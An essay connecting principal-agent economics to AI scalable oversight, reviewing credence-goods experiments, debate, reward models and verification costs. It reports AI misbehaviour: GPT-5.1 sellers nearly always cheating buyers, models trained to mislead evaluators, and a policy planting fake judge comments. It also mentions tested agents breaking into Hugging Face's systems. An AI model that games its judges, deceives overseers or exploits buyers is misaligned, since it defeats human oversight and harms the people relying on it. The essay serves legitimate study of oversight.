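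If the agent kept the output instead, he would choose the right effort in both cases, but his income would vary more. If he were risk-averse and wanted more than 0.5 to make up for the extra risk, the principal would do better with the cruder formula.

### Repairs the buyer can see

Dulleck et al. distinguish three ways in which sellers in credence goods markets can cheat buyers. Undertreatment is supplying a service too small to solve the problem, overtreatment is supplying a larger one than the problem requires, and overcharging is billing for the large service after supplying the small one.

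They tested these markets in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer had either a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. The small service cost the seller 2 and solved only the small problem. The large service cost 6 and solved either. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer, and each received 1.6 if they didn't trade. The seller first posted a price for each service. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what her problem was and chose which service to supply and which price to charge.

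Dulleck et al. separately varied the two rules described earlier, verifiability and liability. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the service the buyer saw. Under liability, he had to solve her problem but could still bill for a service he had not provided. The experiment also varied whether buyers could choose among sellers and whether they could recognise a seller from earlier rounds.

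Standard theory predicts that the market collapses if neither rule is in place. Every seller would supply the small service and charge for the large one. This would solve the buyer's problem half the time, so with whole-number prices she would pay at most 3. The seller would then earn 1, less than the 1.6 he gets by not trading.

Either rule alone should fix this. A liable seller overcharges but always solves the problem. A seller under verifiability can post prices of 6 and 10, which give him a profit of 4 on either service, so he has no reason to supply the wrong one. Buyers can work this out from the prices.

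The results below come from the 360 participants in the simplest version, in which the computer matched buyers and sellers at random and buyers couldn't recognise the sellers. The undertreatment rates cover buyers with large problems, and the overtreatment rates cover those with small ones.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
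| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Letting buyers see the service necessarily stopped overcharging, but it had no significant effect on trade or undertreatment. Buyers under verifiability earned an average of 1.06 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Liability raised trade sharply and achieved most of the possible gains, even though sellers kept overcharging.

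Verifiability failed partly because of the prices sellers posted. Only about 4% of the price pairs gave the seller the same profit on both services. The most common pair was 6 for the small service and 8 for the large one, which gave him profits of 4 and 2, so he earned more by undertreating. Many buyers accepted such offers anyway.

Equal profits didn't guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earned 2 from either service, yet in 38% of cases he gave the large service to a buyer with a small problem. This left her with 2, the same as him, instead of the 6 she would have had from the small service. Dulleck et al. suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer. Other sellers were more honest than theory predicts, which helps explain why the market with neither rule didn't collapse. In that market, 27% of sellers supplied the right service in every round.

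Seeing the service was more useful when buyers could choose among four sellers. Without liability, the share of gains achieved was 13% without verifiability and 34% with it. When buyers could also recognise sellers, these shares were 14% and 46%. With liability alone, the share was over 90% whether or not buyers could recognise sellers.

The experiment is strong evidence that observation can be of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what she needs. It is weaker evidence that better evaluation would solve the problem, because Dulleck et al. didn't test buyers who could diagnose their own needs. Enforcement was also part of the problem, since an undertreated buyer could tell from her earnings that the service had failed but, without liability, couldn't make the seller pay for it.

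The rules of the laboratory game enforced liability perfectly, but Dulleck et al. point out that such enforcement is difficult outside the laboratory. A court may be unable to establish whether a patient is still in pain, for instance, and the result of a treatment can depend on the patient's actions as well as the doctor's.

### Language models as expert sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, compared one-round versions of these markets with people, language models or both. Markets between people were generally the most efficient, because human sellers cared more about buyers and human buyers were more trusting. But language models earned substantially more as sellers than people did, at the buyers' expense.

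Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, as both sellers and buyers. Each market had four of each, with the same service costs and values as in the human experiment. The model answered every question about the rules correctly before it played. In 600 one-round markets, Erlei and Meub varied the rules and the goals they gave the sellers. With neither rule in force, sellers with no stated goal always intended to supply the small service and charge for the large one, and buyers stayed out of the market. With liability, every buyer traded.

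Under verifiability, buyers had all the information they needed to work out when a seller had a reason to cheat, but they mostly responded to whether the prices were low. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings posted average prices of 5 and 9. These give the same profit of 3 on both services, so in theory they signal honesty, but no buyer accepted. Sellers with no stated goal posted 4 and 7, which made the small service more profitable. Every buyer accepted, although a buyer who expected undertreatment would have valued the offer at 10/2 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 she could get by staying out.

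Playing 16 rounds brought buyers into the market but did not make sellers more honest. Erlei and Meub compared these results with those of the human experiment, using the version in which buyers could choose among sellers but not recognise them. The undertreatment rates were as follows.

| Sellers | Neither rule | Verifiability only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 100% |
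| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Erlei and Meub also report that verifiability cut the share of gains achieved from 47% to 9% when sellers had no stated goal. That comparison is doubtful, because if half of all buyers have large problems and sellers undertreat nearly all of them, the share can't average much more than 32%. Buyers in the 47% condition probably happened to have more small problems than the design intended, so the cheating rates are more reliable than the efficiency figures.

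A single sentence about fairness reduced undertreatment far more than letting buyers see the service did. Fair-minded sellers did overtreat more often, apparently to even out earnings, as some human sellers may have done. But a real buyer usually can't check what instructions a seller's model was given. Erlei and Meub note that, in the 2025 experiments, human sellers who cared about buyers could win business from selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model whose goal buyers could see. When buyers couldn't see the goal, they trusted language models less than people.

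Telling buyers about a seller's interests may not protect them if the seller also shapes how they judge the product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the experimenters presented it as a bank's adviser and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot.

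## The case that evaluation is the bottleneck: trained AI systems

Alignment researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems well enough to train them *scalable oversight*, and the meaning of the term has shifted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues wanted to train systems well with only limited human supervision, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one approach, in which a system learns by doing the task and only occasionally asks an expert for feedback, which works if the feedback is right.

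Later researchers stopped taking that for granted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than we are at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as problems.

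Bowman and colleagues also suggested a way to study the problem before such systems exist. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but that neither ordinary people nor the model can do alone, then measure how well ordinary people do with the model's help. In the group's first experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone or unaided people.

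### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it for her. The system considers many sequences of commands, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one that people would rate highly if they saw the predicted video.

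The owner can read the commands, but most sequences are too complicated for her to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the resulting video looks the same as one of a safe diamond, she will give it the same rating.

She could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a good idea but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. They would rather ask the system what happened. If it correctly predicts the video after a break-in, its calculations must somewhere include the robber's tampering with the camera. They therefore consider training a *reporter*, an added part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

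People can supply reliable training answers only for scenes they understand. A reporter could match these answers equally well by translating what the system has worked out into human terms, which is what the owner wants, or by predicting what a person would conclude from the video and the commands. Christiano and colleagues call the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. Their answers differ only when a person would be wrong, which is when the owner needs the reporter.

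Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes. If people label them all correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If people mislabel ten, the human simulator still scores 1,000 and the direct translator scores 990, so training favours the reporter that repeats their mistakes.

The vault example is partly a problem of observation, since a hacked camera no longer shows the room. But the owner also has the commands and the system's activations, which would reveal the theft if she could interpret them. She needs to be able to understand the outcome but not the thief's method, which could be beyond human comprehension, as Cotra explained in a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work. The proposal is therefore less useful to an overseer who couldn't judge the outcome even with an honest description of it.

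### Evaluators with the text in front of them

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge material they can see. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

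Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The wrong outputs in the last column below come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

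| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. When evaluators judged programs from the model trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

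In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions no longer had enough context to answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only respond to how plausible the policy's arguments sounded.

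Chandna and colleagues retrained with the general reward, a newer model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two set-ups. They did find that the code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

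Because of the review, the study is only weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The review even gives some support to the observation view, because accuracy improved when the policy and the reward model could see the passage. It doesn't affect the human error rates before training, when readers with the passage still accepted over 40% of the wrong answers. But other people had established the correct answers by reading without a time limit. The evaluators may have lacked time more than ability, which would make their errors partly a problem of the cost of evaluators' time.

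### Training against a judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on grade-school arithmetic problems and used other language models as judges. The judges weren't given the correct answers, but they saw each problem and its full solution, which was everything they needed to judge it. The table shows how a policy with half a billion parameters did on new problems before training and after 150 steps, with three judges from the same family.

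| Judge's parameters | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, a larger policy improved by 5.4 points. The small policy's accuracy didn't collapse, but it didn't measurably improve either, so the judges weren't the only reason it failed to learn.

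The mistakes could be very simple. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solution got each number right but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge accepted it.

This can happen even if the policy has no intention to deceive. Suppose a judge accepts only one wrong answer in a thousand. It would look reliable in a test, but if the wrong answers it accepts share a feature that a policy can learn to produce, training may make such answers common.

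Better judges reduced the problem in Wang's experiments. The models were all small, and a current frontier model wouldn't miss that sum. But policies improve too, so the judge has to be good enough for the policy it supervises.

### What critics add

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to help weaker judges. Capable AI systems argue against each other, and the judge decides who is right. In a common variant, one system proposes an answer and another criticises it.

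Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training and voted eight times on whether a solution's final answer was correct. In ordinary training, the reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the model being trained also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

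Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, whereas with a critic it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and the 72.6% reached without it.

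The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the fall afterwards may matter more. A designer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited how long the criticisms could be. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to this by default. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution.

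Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately on correct labels. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. So even if a designer has a model that can evaluate the work, the judge may still give poor rewards because it doesn't accept the model's arguments.

### When the judge uses the help

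In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its answer unopposed. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

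Adding a critic raised the score by 14.0 points on one programming pair and by 14.0 and 15.7 on the two puzzle pairs. The programming gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs, both on programming, showed no measurable gain.

In the three successful pairs, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so it got nearly all the help the critic could give. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked less of the work themselves when a critic was present. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. It tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them.

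Almost all of the benefit to judges came from the critic's opening criticism, and further rounds of argument made no difference. This means the method needs less computation, but also that the judge can do little better than the critic. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

In some earlier experiments that favoured debate, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. The debaters may have helped partly with observation, by showing the judge evidence she lacked.

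*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden passage. In five experiments, a total of 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading an argument about it. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote both sides of each debate. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser, who argued for the wrong statement half the time, left it roughly unchanged. With a weighted vote among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

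One debate therefore closed about 28% of the gap between people's initial accuracy and a perfect score, and the vote closed about 36%. But a coin toss would be right half the time, so people who had read a debate were still not very reliable.

AI judges had mixed results. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

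It is unclear how far any of these methods can scale. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) modelled the chance of successful oversight as a function of the abilities of the overseer and the supervised system, and tested the model in four games, including debate. Elasky and colleagues report that the chance of success fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier company using such methods in production.

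### Readable proofs that nobody has judged

A mathematical proof is meant to contain everything a reader needs to judge it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Anyone could read the manuscripts, but at first nobody outside OpenAI could say how many were correct.

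Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, if a mistaken definition fits no object, any theorem about "all such objects" is trivially true, and Lean will accept it. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a result is important, which Lean can't do.

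Human readers must check the remaining results, unless someone writes Lean proofs of them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It said it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. In either case, the wrong sign was visible in the text before anyone noticed the mistake.

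Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because nobody has checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

Some manuscripts were difficult even for experts to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the proof has no good way to tell whether the manuscript or the chatbot is wrong.

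The quality varied, and Infobae quotes another mathematician who found that the papers he looked at cited other researchers' work better. Some of the uncertainty exists because checking hundreds of papers takes a great deal of expert time. But a referee who can't understand an argument needs a clearer proof as well as more time.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Judging work is often easier than producing it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication shows that 83 × 97 is right. If this were true of most work, a weaker overseer could supervise a stronger agent by checking answers she could never have found herself.

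There is some evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing one for AI systems. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of proposed answers correctly. That comparison makes judging look easier than it is, because someone guessing at random would judge about half the answers correctly and solve almost no problems.

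It also compares each model with itself, whereas an overseer may be much weaker than the agent she supervises. Work that is easier to judge than to do can still be too hard for a particular judge. All five stronger models were better at judging than at solving, including the two that gave their judges no measurable help.

How easy a claim is to check also depends on its content. The obvious way to confirm that 8,053 is prime is to try dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 89. The claim that a program works for every input is similarly hard to confirm, but a single input that makes the program fail refutes it. A critic that finds such an input gives the judge something easy to check. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that successful critics mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, reducing how often judges accepted them by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. A critic that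 finds nothing is less informative, because it may have missed a mistake.

Designers can sometimes make work easier to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one in two and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten of them. But if all the checks miss the same kind of mistake, using ten instead of one doesn't help catch it.

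Finding a mistake in the method doesn't always show whether the final answer is wrong. A judge who has to rule only on that answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, may have to solve the problem herself after finding a mistake, in which case judging the answer is as hard as producing it.

Training can also remove the advantage. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of the small models' correct solutions. At that setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 45% of the half-billion-parameter policy's wrong solutions before training and 99% late in training. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the share rose from 16% to 47%. The policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the judges accepted, while the problems were no harder than before.

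A proof checker such as Lean is harder to exploit in this way, because persuasive writing has no effect on it. But someone first has to state the claim formally, and nobody knows how to do that for the quality of a research plan or a piece of advice.

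## The case that the cost and enforceability of judgement are the bottleneck

A principal can know that an agent did bad work and still be unable to act on it. She may be unable to prove it to others, or she may be able to judge one piece of work but not the thousands she needs judged.

### Known to both sides but impossible to prove

Take Hart's power plant again, which buys coal from the mine next door. Suppose the mine could spend 3 to produce cleaner coal, which would be worth an extra 4 to the plant. Both owners can tell clean coal from dirty coal, but neither could prove the difference in court, so a contract that promises extra money for clean coal is unenforceable. They have to bargain over the price after the mine has spent the 3. If they split the gain of 4 equally, the mine gets 2, which is less than it spent. Its owner foresees this and doesn't invest, so together they miss out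 on a net gain of 1.

Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988) developed the theory of such *incomplete contracts*, which leave out some of the situations that matter. One remedy is to change who owns what. If the mine's owner also owned the plant, he would keep the whole 4 and the investment would pay. Joint profit is highest when ownership goes to the party whose unenforceable decisions most affect that profit, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises the result.

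The plant's owner knows whether the coal she got was clean, so she would benefit from better evidence to show a court. A car owner who can't tell whether she needed a new engine would benefit more from a second mechanic's opinion.

### Promises in place of proof

A principal who can't prove her judgement can still promise a bonus for good work, if the agent has reason to believe her. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies how such promises, called implicit contracts, work alongside explicit contracts based on objective measures.

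In a simplified example, a consultant can write a good report each year that is worth 10 to a firm's owner. He needs at least 8 to make the effort worthwhile, so she promises to pay him 8 if the report is good. Once she has it, she could save the 8 by calling it bad, but he would never believe her again and she would lose a profit of 2 in every later year. At an annual interest rate of r, those profits are worth 2/r today, so he can believe her promise only if 2/r is at least 8, which means r is at most 25%.

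Suppose a court could check a cruder measure of his work, and paying him on that measure alone would earn her 1 a year. She could fall back on this after breaking her promise, so she would lose only 1 a year by breaking it, and r would have to be at most 12.5% for her to keep it. If paying him on the cruder measure earned her 2, she would lose nothing by cheating him. Baker and colleagues proved that good enough explicit contracts can make every implicit contract unworkable, even one that would otherwise achieve the best possible result.

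Objective measures can also support a promise. If the cruder measure is useless by itself but raises the relationship's yearly profit from 2 to 3, the owner keeps her word at interest rates of up to 37.5%.

This works only if the owner can recognise a good report, the consultant can tell when the owner is lying about one, and the relationship is worth more to the owner than the bonus she could save by lying. With several consultants, she can reduce the temptation to lie by fixing the total bonus in advance and using her judgement only to divide it, because she then saves nothing by calling good work bad.

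### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is like an incomplete contract, because its designer can't specify the right value for every action in every situation. They cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points. The program learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. They regard gaps in reward functions as routine and largely unavoidable, and they match the causes to those of gaps in contracts.

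| Why a contract is incomplete | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | The designer can't think of every situation |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court can't verify what happened | No known technique can make the reward work in training |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |

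People cope with incomplete contracts partly because they know what others expect of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays him for each box he carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in his path, he walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. He expects to pay for the damage, lose his job or feel ashamed if he breaks it. A robot with the same reward has no reason to avoid the vase. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms, because no designer can write them all into the reward.

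The analogy fails on enforcement, because a designer who sets the reward herself doesn't need a court. Training also doesn't depend on the policy trusting her to keep a promise, whereas the consultant had to trust the firm's owner. But she does need a judgement she can repeat a very large number of times. An expert who spent five minutes judging each of the roughly 683,000 solutions from one round of Uesato and colleagues' training would need about 57,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work.

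She can instead train a reward model on a sample of human judgements, although policies can learn to exploit an automated judge, as Wang's did.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the cost of evaluation grows especially fast for agents that use tools. In their model, each tool and each pair of interacting tools adds at least one aspect of quality to check. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55 in the first case but only 500 of the 5,050 in the second. Wang and Huang prove that the share of aspects checked falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

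The proof assumes that each aspect costs some minimum amount to check. This may be too pessimistic, since one test of a finished program can reveal a fault in any part the program uses.

### Checking a sample

A principal may not have to check everything. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend studied a principal who can always learn the truth by paying for it. In his basic model, the agent makes a fixed payment when he can afford it, and the principal investigates only when the agent claims he can't. This resembles an ordinary loan, where bankruptcy serves as the investigation.

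Suppose a business owes a lender 6 and earns either 10 or 2, with equal probability. If it earns 2, it hands over everything. The owner sees the earnings, but the lender has to pay 1 to check them. If the lender never checked, the owner would always claim to have earned 2. Checking every such claim would keep the owner honest at an average cost of 0.5.

Random checks are cheaper. Suppose she checks a share p of these claims and takes all the earnings if he lied. After earning 10, he keeps 4 if he is honest. If he lies, he keeps 8 when she doesn't check and nothing when she does. Honesty is at least as good for him when

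4 ≥ 8(1 − p),

so checking half the claims is enough, and the average cost falls to 0.25. If she could also fine him 32 for lying, she would need to check only one claim in ten, at an average cost of 0.05. Since he is now always honest, every check confirms what he said. The lender will be tempted to save the money and skip it, so she must be able to commit herself to checking.

Random checks could cut the number of judgements in training just as sharply. Suppose an automatic test gives a reward of 1 to solutions that cheat, and an expert audits one solution in a thousand. She would judge 683 solutions instead of 683,000, and the work would take her 57 hours. If any cheating she found received a reward of −1,000 instead of 1, the average reward for cheating would be just below zero.

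But the business owner can read the contract and see that lying won't pay, while a policy normally learns from the rewards it has already received. If it cheats in one solution in a thousand, it will cheat about 683 times in the round, and the expert will on average catch fewer than one of these. The rest will earn the full reward. The expected reward is right, but training may have to run for a long time before the sampled rewards reflect it, and a rare penalty of −1,000 can make learning unstable. The expert must also judge each audited solution correctly, so sampling doesn't help if she can't recognise cheating.

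### When doing the work gets cheaper faster than checking it

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to check AI systems' work will limit how much the economy gains from it. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In the simple version of their model, the cost of automating task i and the cost of verifying the result are

c_A(i) = i/K and c_H(i) = w · t(i)/S.

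K stands for computing power and the knowledge available to AI systems, w is the wage, and S is people's accumulated experience. The term t(i) is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge. Automating a task pays if c_A is below w, and people can afford to verify it if c_H is below a budget B.

Suppose w, S and B are all 1, and t is spread evenly between 0 and 2 at every level of difficulty. People can then verify half of all tasks. If K is 0.4, firms automate 40% of tasks and can verify half of those, or 20% of the total. If K doubles, they automate 80% and can verify 40%, so verified and unverified work both double. However large K becomes, the verified share can't exceed 50%.

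It could even fall. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain experience by doing the kind of work that firms automate, or by practising in simulations. If the time spent on these falls by a fifth, S eventually falls to 0.8, and people can afford to verify only 40% of tasks. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that Catalini and colleagues cite a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That fits the mechanism but doesn't measure how the cost of checking has changed.

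The model assumes much of its conclusion, because in it computing power directly lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of verifying it. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that help people check faster, but they are sceptical about using AI to check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots. They represent this risk with a penalty whose size they assume. Mathematics is a partial counterexample, since Lean lets computers check formal proofs. The model also takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and its graphs use illustrative numbers. Without estimates from data, it can show how a gap between doing and checking might open, but not how large the gap is.

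Catalini and colleagues include the wait for a result in the cost of verification, along with the price of a judgement. A programmer learns about a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. They count the wait as a cost because someone is liable for the investment in the meantime. But if nobody can tell during those years whether the investment was good, the principal's problem is partly one of evaluation, and a larger budget may not solve it.

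### A company with more code than reviewers

Software companies offer a more direct test, because programmers normally have a colleague review each proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

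| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as the number of reviewers did. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

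This looks like a shortage of reviewers' time. The reviewers had the code, and the company had previously relied on people like them to judge it. But a silent approval could mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, skimmed it, or couldn't follow it. We can't tell which from He and colleagues' data.

The company's loss from the missing reviews is also unclear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after adding AI-written code, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss later failures and code that is hard to maintain. If the missing reviews would have caught few mistakes, the company may have been right not to pay for them.

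The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies' experiences may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

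Automated review can save time, but someone may still have to check its output. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code. Its evidence is correlational, and the interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much code to read.

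### Reading the records after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

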